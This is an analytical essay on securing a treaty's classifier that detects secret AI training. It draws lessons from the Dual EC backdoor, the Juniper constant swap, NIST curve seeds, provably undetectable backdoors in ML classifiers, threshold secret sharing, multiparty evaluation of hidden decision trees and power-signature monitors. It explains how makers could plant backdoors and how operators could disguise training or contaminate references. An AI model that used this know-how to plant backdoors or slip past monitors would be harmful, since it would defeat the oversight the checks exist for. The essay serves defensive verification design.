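Dual EC uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve (a curve whose points one can add together and multiply by whole numbers). At each step, the generator multiplies Q by a secret number to get its output and P by the same number to get the next secret number. In 2007, Shumow and Ferguson of Microsoft showed in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* that anyone who knows the number d for which P = dQ can compute the next secret number from an output. Whoever chose P and Q could easily have chosen them so as to know d.

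A small version of the trick uses powers and keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Let Q = 5 and d = 3. Then P is 10, the remainder of 5^3 = 125. If the secret number is 7, the output is 17, the remainder of 5^7, and the next secret number is 14, the remainder of 10^7. Someone who knows d can work out that next secret number by cubing the output, because 17^3 = 4,913 also leaves 14. They can then predict every later output. With numbers this small, anyone could find d by trial and error, but nobody knows a practical way to find it at full size.

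Shumow and Ferguson were careful not to accuse NIST of planting a backdoor, but emails that became public in 2014 look more incriminating. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces an October 2004 exchange in which John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key opens the backdoor. Johnson added that a public method could have produced Q instead, but the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he wasn't allowed to discuss it publicly.

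NIST depended on the NSA for expertise. In a draft about generators of this kind, Kelsey wrote that he had reached the limit of his competence and asked for help, including from the NSA. A classifier agency could easily become dependent in the same way if only one or two members have engineers who understand large AI clusters.

An international body didn't provide much of a check either. By 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had drafted a standard for generating random numbers that didn't include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC and the NSA's points. ISO published a standard containing Dual EC two years later.

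Users could generate their own points, but then they couldn't get the US government's security certification. NIST kept Dual EC after the 2007 warning, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. In September 2013, newspapers reported on classified NSA memos that appeared to confirm the backdoor. NIST immediately advised against using Dual EC, and NIST (2014) removed it from the draft of the revised standard the following April. Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) announced the final version, eight years after the warning.

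Nobody outside the NSA has shown that anyone knows d for the official points. To find out what someone who knew d could do, Bernstein and other researchers put their own points into four software libraries and attacked the encrypted connections. Using a cluster of 16 processors, they recovered the generator's secret state in a few seconds for one library and in about three hours for the harder case of another.

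### A constant that somebody swapped

Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, used Dual EC with its own Q. According to *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, an intruder got into Juniper's source code in 2012 and replaced that Q with another. The intruder also changed the expected answer in the software's self-test, so the test still passed. Juniper shipped the intruder's Q until December 2015. No test of the output could have revealed the swap, because the numbers looked as random as before. Juniper initially fixed the problem by restoring its old Q, and it has never explained how it generated that value.

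A treaty's classifier would need protection against the same kind of swap. Rahman and Tajdari want hardware to check the classifier's weights before running it, so that nobody can substitute a version that labels everything as inference. The reference value for that check should be stored where an intruder can't change it, such as in a published commitment. But the check only ensures that the agreed file is the one that runs, and the agency may already have rigged that file.

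### The curve seeds and the clock

The NSA also supplied the seeds for a family of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. Hashing a seed produces part of a curve's equation, so the supplier cannot choose the equation directly. But the supplier could still try seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the NSA never explained the seeds. The best available explanation was that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered a bounty for the answer. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had found it. The seeds came from drand48, a standard random number generator, started from the computer's clock, and not from a joke.

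Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the procedure and got the same seeds. The seed for P-256, one of the curves that Dual EC uses, was the 1,842nd candidate the generator produced when started from a clock reading of 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

Roughly half of the valid candidates never appeared in the standard, and nobody knows why. Valsorda therefore generously assumes that the NSA could pick any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates. That makes 63 million × 16, or about 2^30 possible seeds. Bernstein and Lange had earlier described a way to target a hypothetical class of weak curves with 2^70 choices, about a trillion times as many.

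The NSA could have avoided most of this suspicion by publishing its program and the clock readings in 1997. Other designers tried to avoid it by taking seeds from the digits of π and e, but this still leaves the maker some freedom. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) models an authority that can choose any curve the public will accept. If the public would accept any of 16 famous constants, 8 hash functions and 8 ways of writing the digits down, the authority has 1,024 curves to choose from and can present its favourite as the obvious one.

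Choosing among a thousand curves, or even a billion, is probably harmless, because a useful secret weakness would have to be very rare. But classifiers often make ordinary mistakes. Suppose one random forest in a hundred happens to fail to flag a friendly state's disguised training. An agency that privately tries 500 seeds has a 99 percent chance of finding such a forest. It could then truthfully show that it had used the agreed recordings and program.

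### Backdoors that testing can't find

A maker who controls the classifier's training can do much more harm. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it sell customers advice on changing a few digits of their application so that the bank always approves it.

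In Goldwasser and colleagues' definition, the backdoor key lets its holder change any input slightly so that it gets the opposite classification. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered classifier from an honestly trained one. An efficient algorithm is, roughly, one whose running time doesn't grow too fast as the classifier gets bigger. They prove two main results, which differ in how much of the classifier the person checking it can see.

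| | The checker can only run the classifier | The checker can read the classifier and its training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any | Two simple kinds of neural network with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain problems about lattices or random networks are hard |
| Can someone who sees a disguised input make new ones? | No | Yes, in the main construction |

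Nearly all of modern cryptography relies on the assumption in the left column. The right column is more surprising, because the maker can run the agreed program on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

A maker could use such a backdoor to let its own country's training pass, and the tests that states might run before signing would be unlikely to reveal it. If one ordinary workload in a billion triggered the backdoor, a state that submitted 1,000 recordings of ordinary workloads would have a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it.

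The theorem may not carry over directly to a treaty's classifier. The classifiers built so far are random forests, so only the left column covers them. A state that could read the forest might well spot the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide their general construction from someone who reads the code. Extra machinery would be harder to hide if the treaty published the code and kept only a file of trees secret. To use the backdoor, the operator would also have to make real chips produce the right pattern in noisy measurements. The proofs assume the key's holder can alter the input at will, though a variant of the construction tolerates some noise.

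### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

A state may not be able to destroy a backdoor in a neural network classifier by training it a little more. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a maker can rewrite any neural network so that the usual method of further training doesn't change the network at all.

Adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the classifier's results works better. If the noise is larger than the change that sets off the backdoor, the backdoor stops working. But a maker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to respond to a larger change, and too much noise prevents the classifier from distinguishing training from inference.

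Another technique, common in theoretical computer science, works when the correct score, without a backdoor, is a simple weighted sum. In the toy classifier, undisguised training has features (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) and should score 0.83. The verifier splits these features into random parts, such as (0.6, 0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.4), and submits each part separately. The parts score 0.57 and 0.26, which add up to 0.83, and the classifier never receives the input that would have set off the backdoor. To still affect the result, a backdoor would have to give wrong scores on a good share of random inputs, and ordinary tests would find that.

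The trick doesn't work for forests, because the scores of the parts don't add up to the score of the whole. Rahman and Tajdari tried logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum, but it was less accurate than the forest. A treaty could accept lower accuracy in exchange for a classifier that is easier to protect from its maker. I doubt the states would choose this, since the weaker classifier would also be easier for everyone else to fool.

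### A seed that nobody chose

A better remedy is for the states to generate the parameters jointly. They would agree on the recordings, the labels and the fitting program, and then produce the random seed together. In a random forest, the seed determines which recordings each tree learns from and which features the tree can consider at each branching point. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest something similar, in which a group of servers, at least one of them honest, flips coins jointly.

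Suppose states A and B want a seed between 0 and 999. Each picks a number, and the seed is the last three digits of the sum. If A announces 417 first, B can choose the seed. To get 250, B announces 833, because 417 + 833 = 1,250.

Commitments prevent this:

1. A and B publish fingerprints of the recordings and the program.
2. A picks 417, B picks 862, and each publishes a commitment to its number.
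3. Both reveal their numbers and check them against the commitments.
4. The sum is 1,279, so the seed is 279.

If either state picks its number at random, every seed is equally likely whatever the other picked, so each state needs to trust only itself. The states must agree on the recordings before anyone reveals a number, or one of them could argue for recordings that suit the seed. A real seed would also be much longer than three digits.

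Once the seed is public, anyone with the same recordings and program can repeat the fitting and should get exactly the same forest, provided the treaty also fixes the software version and the arithmetic.

### When one side refuses to reveal

One party has to reveal its number first. Suppose A reveals 417 while B still holds 862. B can then work out that the seed will be 279, fit the forest on its own computers, and test the disguise it wants to use. If the forest detects the disguise, B can claim to have lost its number.

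The treaty might require the parties to start again with new numbers, or to use A's number alone. Either way, B gets a second chance at a random forest that misses the disguise. If each forest has a 10 percent chance of missing it, B's chance of success rises to 19 percent (1 − 0.9^2). With nine restarts, it rises to 65 percent.

Two parties can't completely remove this advantage just by exchanging messages, so the treaty needs something else. It could treat a refusal to reveal the number as a violation and make B switch off its chips, but B might have lost the file by accident. B could give pieces of its number to other states in advance, as the agency might with its nonce. Or the seed could be the result of a calculation on both numbers that takes a day, however many computers one uses. If the states have an hour to reveal their numbers, B has to decide whether to reveal its own before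 it can know the seed. The slow calculation seems best to me, because nobody has to judge whether B is lying about losing its number.

### Checking the origin gives away the parameters

B's refusal points to a larger problem, which is that anyone who can check a classifier's origin by repeating its training can also copy the classifier. B could test the forest because it had the recordings, the program and the seed, so it also had the secret parameters.

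If every state has the recordings, keeping the seed secret wouldn't help much, since a new seed alone probably changes few verdicts. B could fit a few hundred forests to them with its own seeds and adjust its training until nearly all of the forests passed it.

The agency could instead keep the recordings secret, especially the disguised examples, and commit to them before the states make the seed. B then couldn't fit the forest and wouldn't know when to refuse. But the states wouldn't know what the recordings contained either, so the agency could leave out examples that expose a friendly state's disguise, or label some of them as inference. Goldwasser and colleagues think existing statistical methods would probably detect a backdoor planted through doctored data, but someone would have to be allowed to examine the recordings.

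The options differ in who gets to look, and when:

| Who repeats the fitting | What the states learn | Who gets the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Every state, before use | The classifier came from the agreed ingredients | Every state |
| A few engineers from each state | Their own engineers' word for it | The engineers, and perhaps their governments |
| Every state, after the version retires | The same as the first row, but too late to stop any rigging | Every state, once the version is out of use |
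| A sealed machine that prints only a fingerprint | Whether the fingerprint matches the commitment | Nobody, if the machine is sound |

The engineers in the second row would add a lot of risk. Suppose the agency has five fitters, seven states send two engineers each, and each person has a 1 percent chance of leaking in a year, a figure made up for illustration. Adding the engineers raises the chance of at least one leak in a year from 5 to 17 percent. The 17 percent is probably too low, since the visiting engineers work for the governments that most want the parameters.

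A zero-knowledge proof of the fitting could replace the sealed machine, as could a joint computation in which each state holds only a piece of the secret. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that proving honest training takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and that it solves the problem only when the maker supplies nothing but computing power. If the maker also supplies expertise, such as choosing features or inventing disguises, a proof that it followed its own recipe doesn't show that the recipe is good. NIST had the same difficulty with Dual EC, whose recipe was public from the start.

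The agency could also reveal some classifiers so that states could check for rigging while another stayed secret. It would prepare 20, each from a joint seed, and commit to all of them. The states would then draw 19 at random, open them and repeat the fitting. If the agency had rigged one, they would have a 95 percent chance of catching it. The last classifier would stay secret and go into use. But if all 20 came from the same recordings, an operator could learn nearly everything about the last from the 19 open ones. The agency would need a separate stock of disguised examples for each classifier, so it would have to invent 20 times as many disguises for every version it used.

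## Splitting the secret between parties: threshold sharing and a lost election key

In most of the arrangements so far, at least one person or machine has the whole classifier and can copy it. The parties could instead split the parameters so that each holds a piece that is useless alone. Cryptographers have known how to do this since 1979. It works well for a secret that people rarely need, such as an election's decryption key, but less well for a classifier that has to run all day.

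### How to split a number

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six can open the cabinet but no five can. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method, threshold sharing, gives each scientist a single number instead. It splits a secret into n such numbers, called shares, so that any k of them recover the secret and fewer than k reveal nothing about it.

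For k = 2, the method uses a straight line, because two points determine a line and one point doesn't. Suppose the secret is an alarm threshold of 0.62, written as 62. Whoever splits it picks a random slope, here 15, and hands out points on the line

f(x) = 62 + 15x,

keeping only the remainder after division by 97 (arithmetic "modulo 97"). State A gets f(1) = 77 and state B gets f(2) = 92. An agency gets f(3), which is 107, or 10 modulo 97. The secret is f(0).

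A and B can recover the secret together. The line rises by 92 − 77 = 15 in one step, so its value one step before 77 is 77 − 15 = 62. A and the agency can also recover the secret. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the line goes from 77 to 10, a change of −67, which equals 30 modulo 97. Over two steps, that is 15 per step, which again gives 62.

From its own share, A knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 77 modulo 97. The secret could be 20 with a slope of 57, or 80 with a slope of 94, since 80 + 94 = 174 and 174 − 97 = 77. Each possible secret from 0 to 96 fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so A learns nothing about the secret from its share. The method uses remainders because in ordinary arithmetic with a positive slope, A could infer from a share of 77 that the threshold was below 0.77.

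Larger values of k require curves instead of lines, but a share is never longer than the secret. If a forest takes up 700,000 bits, each party stores less than 90 kilobytes.

The parties can also change their shares without changing the secret. Adding 25x to the line gives new shares of 5, 45 and 85. A thief who stole A's old share, 77, and later B's new one, 45, would compute the wrong secret, 12. Shamir recommends changing the shares often, so that thieves can't collect them one at a time. This only works if the holders destroy their old shares.

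A holder can also lie about its share. If B hands over 93 instead of 92, A calculates a slope of 16 and a secret of 61. B knows its real share, so it can still work out the true secret once it sees A's share. To prevent this, the parties could publish commitments to all the shares at the start.

### The election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) ran its 2025 election on Helios, an electronic voting system. According to the notice IACR (2025) published on 21 November, the three members of the election committee acted as trustees, and each held part of the key material. Decrypting the result required all three, because the association wanted to prevent any two from fixing the outcome or reading individual votes.

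One trustee then irretrievably lost their private key, an honest mistake according to the notice. The other two had uploaded their parts of the decryption, and the election's public page showed that the third was missing. Without it, nobody could recover the result. The association voided the election and started a new one that day, with the same candidates and electoral roll, to run until 20 December. The trustee who lost the key resigned, and the association decided to require only two of the three trustees for decryption in future and to give them a written procedure.

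Schneier (2025) reported the case on his security blog in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. One reader asked whether any two trustees could now collude. They could, although the original rule was meant to prevent this. Another reader suggested having five trustees and requiring three to decrypt, which would tolerate two lost keys and still prevent two dishonest trustees from decrypting anything.

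The association could repeat its election within a month, and its members had little reason to doubt that the loss was an accident. But under a treaty, a state that says it has lost its share might be refusing to hand it over, and the other parties couldn't tell which from the missing share alone. If they couldn't recover the parameters, monitoring would stop until engineers had fitted a new classifier.

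### Two rivals and an agency

Threshold sharing determines who can read a classifier, while the k-of-n signatures on flexHEG updates determine who can change it. Shamir thought threshold sharing was ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", a description that fits two rival states fairly well. He also warned that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group.

With a two-of-two rule, A and B each hold a share and there is no agency. Neither can read the parameters without the other, but either can stop the monitoring by withholding its share. A state that wants to train could therefore block the checks first. Everyone would notice the blocked checks, whereas a one-sided leak could go unnoticed. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, both states would have to switch off their chips until the checks resumed. But a state with few chips might accept that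 to make a rival with many switch off too.

A two-of-three rule adds the agency as a third holder, so monitoring can continue if any one holder loses its share or refuses to use it. But the agency and A can then reconstruct the parameters without B, and B would have no way of knowing. A state that distrusts the agency as much as Iran distrusts the IAEA would probably reject this.

Under a three-of-three rule, A and the agency learn nothing without B. Of these arrangements, this is the safest against leaks but the easiest to block, because monitoring stops if any one holder refuses to take part or accidentally loses its share. The cryptographers' election failed under the same rule.

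The table assumes that each holder has a 5 percent chance per year of losing its share and a 5 percent chance of letting state A steal it, and that these events are independent. I made up both figures.

| Arrangement | Secret lost by accident | A gets the whole secret | Who can stop the monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency alone | 5% | 5% | The agency |
| Two of two | 10% | 5% | Either state |
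| Two of three | 0.7% | 10% | Any two holders |
| Three of three | 14% | 0.25% | Any one holder |
| Three of three, with spare copies | 0.7% | 1% | Any one holder |
| Three of five, adding two neutral states | 0.1% | 1.4% | Any three holders |

If a member state is the thief, two-of-three sharing is twice as risky as trusting the agency alone, because state A already has one share and can steal the second from either state B or the agency.

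No sharing rule can let B and the agency carry on after A loses its share and also stop them from leaving A out, because if they can reconstruct the secret without A's share, they can do so whether or not A still has it. But each holder can guard against accidents by keeping a spare copy of its own share in a second safe, as in the fifth row, which assumes the second safe has the same chances of loss and theft as the first. Accidental loss is then as unlikely as under two-of-three, and A's chance of stealing everything is about a tenth of what it is under two-of-three.

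For two rivals and an agency, that is probably the best of these rules, because the failures that remain are mainly deliberate refusals, which a treaty can penalise. Three-of-five looks about as good in the table, but only if the neutral states really are neutral. If both are A's allies, A can read the parameters whenever it likes.

### Why a classifier is harder to split than a key

The election trustees needed their keys only once, after the voting ended. Each had to use their own key to compute part of the decryption, so nobody had to assemble the whole key. Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Three executives insert their cards into a machine, which rebuilds the signature key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The machine contains no secrets between cheques, so nobody has to guard it against inspection.

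A treaty's classifier would have to judge workloads all day, so a machine that rebuilt it from its shares would have to keep it in memory almost permanently. A thief could then steal the classifier from that machine without needing any of the shares.

A classifier is also harder to replace than a key. A computer can generate a new key in a moment, but somebody has to invent new disguises for a new classifier.

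Threshold sharing still suits secrets that the parties rarely need, such as backup copies of the parameters, retired versions awaiting disclosure, and the nonce that opens a commitment.

### Computing with the pieces

The parties can avoid rebuilding the classifier by computing directly on their shares, which is called secure multi-party computation. Lindell's *Secure Multiparty Computation* describes two important requirements. Privacy means that each party learns only its own output, and correctness means that the output is right.

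The toy classifier shows the basic idea. In tenths, its weights are 5, 3 and 2, and the features of undisguised training are 9, 8 and 7. The score is 45 + 24 + 14 = 83, or 0.83 in the original units. The parties split each weight into two random-looking numbers that add up to it modulo 97, and give one to a server run by A and the other to a server run by B. Each server multiplies its numbers by the features and adds the results.

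| | Rhythm weight | Dips weight | Traffic weight | Part of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's server | 40 | 12 | 90 | 19 |
| B's server | 62 | 88 | 9 | 64 |
| Sum modulo 97 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 83 |

Neither server has learned a single weight, but together they have the right score.

A real system would have to do more than this example, in which both servers see the telemetry. To hide the telemetry too, the servers would have to multiply two hidden numbers, which requires either messages between them or heavier encryption. They also shouldn't reveal the score of 83, because an operator who collects enough scores can calculate the weights. Instead, they would have to compare the score with a hidden threshold and reveal only the verdict. Comparing numbers split into shares is much harder than adding them, and a forest consists mostly of comparisons.

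### A hidden decision tree, step by step

*Silent Guardians* (Li and Zhang, 2026) describes a way for two servers to evaluate a decision tree without seeing the tree or the data, and without communicating with each other. The owner encrypts the tree's thresholds and leaf labels, sends them to both servers, and can then go offline.

For example, a small decision tree might first test whether rhythm is above 0.5. If it is, the tree tests whether dips is above 0.4. If it isn't, the tree tests whether traffic is above 0.6. Passing either second test means the tree classifies the workload as training. The workload here is training with irregular timing, and its features are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7.

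1. **Select the features.** The owner publishes an encrypted map showing which feature each branching point tests. The operator combines the map with its own features to produce an encrypted value for each branching point, without learning which feature went where.
2. **Compare them with the thresholds.** Each server does this one binary digit at a time, starting from the lowest, and ends up with a share of the answer. The hidden answers here are no for rhythm, yes for dips and yes for traffic. The servers make all three comparisons, so their work doesn't reveal which path the workload took.
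3. **Count the wrong turns.** Each leaf gets one point for every branch on its path that contradicts a comparison. The leaf for yes and then yes gets 1, yes-no gets 2, no-yes gets 0, and no-no gets 1. The correct leaf is the one with 0.
4. **Hide the other leaves.** The servers multiply each count by a random number, which leaves 0 unchanged and makes the others meaningless. They also add a random multiple of the count to each label, so that only the correct label stays readable, and shuffle the leaves.
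5. **Rebuild the answer.** The recipient subtracts one server's shares from the other's, finds the 0 and reads the label beside it, which is "training".

The comparison in step 2 goes through the binary digits from lowest to highest. At each digit, the feature counts as larger if its digit is larger, or if the two digits match and it already counted as larger. For example, when 6 (110 in binary) is compared with 5 (101), 6 does not count as larger after the lowest digit. It does after the middle digit, and this doesn't change at the top digit because the two top digits match.

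The recipient can also check the answer. It picks a secret number and sends it, encrypted, to both servers. They return the label, along with the label multiplied by that number. If one server alters the label, it has almost no chance of making the product match.

A treaty would have to adapt this design. In Li and Zhang's version, the operator supplies the data and receives the answer. Under a treaty, the answer should go to the verifier instead, so that the operator can't use it to probe the classifier. Li and Zhang also assume that the operator enters honest data, but a cheating state could enter the features of harmless inference. To prevent this, a sealed sensor could calculate and encrypt the features. The sensor's designers would need to know which features to calculate, so the list of features would probably be public, while the trees and the threshold stayed secret.

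The recipient shouldn't see how each tree voted either. For a related type of model that sums the outputs of many trees, Li and Zhang add random numbers that cancel out in the total. A forest could do the same, though the servers would still have to compare the total with the hidden alarm threshold.

### What it costs

Li and Zhang hide a tree's shape by adding dummy branching points until every path has the same length. A tree with eight levels and 100 real branching points would grow to 255 branching points. One evaluation of a tree that size took about 40 seconds with the operator and servers far apart, so 400 evaluations would take a pair of servers about 4.4 hours and require the operator to send about 3 gigabytes. Each extra level roughly doubles the work, and one evaluation of a tree with 13 levels took 21 minutes.

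Other methods are faster but make stronger assumptions. Li and Zhang also tested an earlier protocol by Zheng and colleagues, in which the servers exchange messages constantly. On a fast local network, it evaluated the same eight-level tree in a tenth of a second. But it assumes that both servers follow the protocol, and rival states would have to put their servers close together to get that speed.

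In *Kangaroo*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) evaluated a forest of 969 trees over a long-distance network at an average of 60 milliseconds per tree, using encryption that can process many hidden numbers at once. In their main design, one server owns the whole model. That would suit a single agency whose members won't show it their telemetry, but the agency could still leak the parameters. Xu and colleagues say their approach extends naturally to two servers that hold the model jointly, but the 60-millisecond figure is for the single-owner design.

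The last column below shows how many machines it would take to check one random half-minute per chip per day for 100,000 chips, assuming times grow in proportion to the number of trees.

| Method | One verdict from 400 trees | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhang, servers far apart | 4.4 hours | About 18,400 pairs |
| Zheng and colleagues, servers close together | 41 seconds | About 47 pairs |
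| Xu and colleagues, one server owns the model | 24 seconds | About 28 |

Checking every half-minute window would take 80,000 machines, almost one per chip, even at 24 seconds per check. But a sample could be enough, because a secret training run on 1,000 chips for a month would still contribute 30,000 windows to it. Joint evaluation of a hidden forest is therefore probably practical for sampled checks if the two servers are close together, but Li and Zhang's stronger protection is still far too slow.

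### Collusion, refusals and memory

All the two-server methods assume that the servers don't collude. Li and Zhang suggest renting them from two cloud companies without telling either about the other, which wouldn't work if the treaty's members run the servers themselves. Rival states have a good reason not to collude, since B would be helping A to cheat, but the two might agree to cheat together at the expense of the treaty's other members. A could also break into B's server, which would give it the same information as collusion.

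Parties who colluded might not leave a trace. They could copy their shares and combine them on a private computer while the official servers kept working normally. Once they had the parameters, changing the shares wouldn't help, and the treaty would need a new classifier.

A party can also stop the computation. In Li and Zhang's design, a server never receives the verdict, so a state can't make its server fail only when there is an alarm. But a state knows when it is training and could make its server fail on those days. The treaty could allow a few failures and treat any more as alarms. It would then need a way to assign blame, because the recipient's check can detect a wrong answer but can't identify which server altered it. B could sabotage its own server to make A look guilty. Zero-knowledge proofs from each server might settle such disputes, but they would require even more computation.

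Splitting the parameters also doesn't hide them from the agency's engineers if those engineers fit the classifier and then hand out the shares. The parties could instead fit it jointly, using secret shares of their recordings and a jointly made seed, so that nobody sees the finished forest. Fitting the forest this way would probably take far more computing than evaluating it.

Even then, each party would remember the recordings it contributed. If A supplied half of the disguised examples, it would know that the classifier had learned to detect those disguises. It could train its own forest on its half and practice evading it. Classifiers are worse at catching unfamiliar disguises, so a state has a strong incentive to contribute its weaker ones and keep the best for itself. The agency can reduce this advantage by inventing most of the disguises itself, but its staff would then know which ones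 the classifier had learned.

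## References recorded at the operator's site: signature checks and warhead templates

The classifiers described so far learn to recognize training, so the verifier has to guess how an operator might disguise it. A verifier could instead record the operator's permitted work and question anything that doesn't match. It would make these recordings on the operator's own chips, with the operator's help. The operator would then know roughly what the recordings contained, so there would be less to keep secret, and it might be able to corrupt them.

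### The signature check

Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code on some of the operator's chips. The inspectors confirm what the chips are running, such as inference on one particular model, and record the chips' power draw during that workload. This recording is the workload's signature. After the inspectors leave, the verifier checks only whether later measurements stay close to an approved signature. If they don't, inspectors read the code again, and either find a violation or record a new kind of permitted work.

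A signature comes from the operator's own systems, whereas a classifier fitted to labelled training may have learned from different chips and software. A signature check also accepts a much narrower range of measurements. In the toy example, training with irregular timing passed the classifier because its score was 0.58, although it looked nothing like inference. Suppose a signature check requires each feature to be within 0.1 of ordinary inference, which had a rhythm of 0.2, dips of 0.1 and traffic of 0.3. The disguised training, at 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7, fails on all three. Even an operator who knows this rule exactly has to change all three features at once, which would probably slow its training a lot.

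The main drawback is that this requires access to code, which states and companies guard closely. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site, with limited contact with their home countries for a while. The operator could at least run its model on harmless data, since answering questions about sports should look much like answering questions about cybersecurity.

### What the verifier can still hide

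The operator knows which workloads the inspectors recorded, so it can run them again, put its own probe on the cable, and make a close copy of the reference. Hiding the recordings from it would therefore achieve little.

The verifier could still hide the model it fits to the recordings, though an operator with similar recordings and the published method could fit a similar one. The threshold is a slightly better secret, because it depends on how many false alarms the verifier will tolerate. The control tests are probably the best secret. They are examples of known training that the verifier uses to check that its monitor still works, and it can record them on its own chips, so the operator never has to see them.

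### A test on one chip

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Tom Kimpson, November 2026) reports what appears to be the first test of a signature check that uses an external sensor. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one NVIDIA chip while it sat idle, ran inference, trained a small language model or did other computing.

The check uses an isolation forest, which splits recordings at random and gives high scores to those it separates from the rest in a few splits. Kimpson fitted it only to declared work (idling, reading prompts and generating text), then set the threshold so that 5 percent of the five-second windows in a second set of declared recordings scored above it. The monitor raised an alarm when it flagged three of five successive windows.

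The monitor was built without examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the training windows in each of five groups of disguises. One day's recordings also contained 188 short bursts of training hidden among inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, although an alarm was already on when 47 of them began.

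The classifier raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would raise about 270,000 alarms a day, so an agency would need a stricter rule before sending inspectors. The chip was idle for nearly all of those hours. It ran inference for only about half an hour without an alarm, which is too short to rule out a rate of six alarms an hour during inference.

An alarm here means only that the work doesn't match the declaration, so it can't show whether undeclared work is training. When the chip ran ordinary non-AI computing that nobody had declared, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. A treaty would have to make operators declare everything they run, and new kinds of work would need new recordings.

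The results are promising, but Kimpson didn't test an operator that adapts its disguises to the check, or the diluted LoRA that was hardest to detect in earlier experiments. The margin was also thin, since the threshold was 0.629 and the hidden training closest to declared work scored as low as 0.658. An operator with a stolen copy of the model might be able to close that gap, though nobody has tried.

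### Loud and silent failures

Kimpson also tested an incomplete reference. When the reference contained only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time that the chip sat idle. The verifier can see from the alarms that something is wrong and record the missing workload.

In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarms on declared work. Kimpson produced one by leaving idle time out of the recordings used to fit the model but keeping it in those used to set the threshold, which an honest inspector could do by mistake. The idle windows scored high and raised the threshold to 0.786, so the monitor missed all 188 hidden bursts.

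An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training while the inspectors are recording the reference. The check then learns to accept training as permitted work. Kimpson found that a little of this contamination could be enough to hide some kinds of training, and that it made false alarms rarer, so the monitor would seem to be working well.

Control tests can expose some of these failures. The working monitor flagged every window of undisguised training, while the one with the raised threshold flagged 0.17 percent, so a single control would have revealed the problem. But contamination can hide subtle training while the monitor still flags undisguised training almost every time, so the controls must resemble the disguised training that the verifier is worried about. An operator who knew the controls could try to keep the contamination below the level they would detect, which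 is a good reason to keep them secret.

The integrity of the reference therefore matters more for custody than its secrecy. A thief with a copy of the model still has to make training look like inference, but an operator who has contaminated the reference may hardly need to disguise training. The verifier should worry most about what the chips are running while it records. Inspectors could wipe the machines, install the agreed code themselves and supply the inputs. They would also have to return to update the reference, because one recorded over a few minutes on one day wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of inference on other days.

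Baker and colleagues suggest recording permitted work on the verifier's own chips. This would keep the operator from contaminating the recordings, but the signatures would have to carry over from one chip to another. Kimpson had trouble across different days even on a single chip, which suggests this could be difficult.

### Warhead templates

Nuclear weapons laboratories have faced a similar problem since the late 1980s. A treaty that requires states to dismantle warheads needs a way to confirm that each one is real, but states won't let foreign inspectors see how their warheads work. One solution is for inspectors to compare each warhead with a template, which is a stored radiation measurement of a genuine warhead. Neither side can freely open the template once it is in use, because the inspectors mustn't read it and the host (the state that owns the warheads) mustn't change it.

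Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, call the authenticity of the first warhead the most fundamental challenge. If the host supplies a fake for the template, every matching fake will pass, the same failure that a contaminated signature causes.

The usual answer is to take the reference from a weapon in service. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes a procedure in which inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile base and a joint team picks a weapon at random. Both sides then accompany the weapon, under tamper-proof seals, to the site where technicians dismantle it. A state that wanted to cheat would have to put fakes on its own missiles, which would weaken its deterrent.

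Inspectors could also pick chips at random while the chips are serving customers. But a data centre can do some training alongside its inference without giving up much, so random selection would be weaker evidence for chips than for missiles. The inspectors would still need to control the code.

### Information barriers and joint keys

The template also needs a machine that can use it without revealing it. This machine, called an information barrier, takes sensitive measurements and displays only a pass or a fail. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* explains that both sides have to trust it at once. The host has to believe that it reveals nothing beyond the result, and the inspector has to believe that a pass is real.

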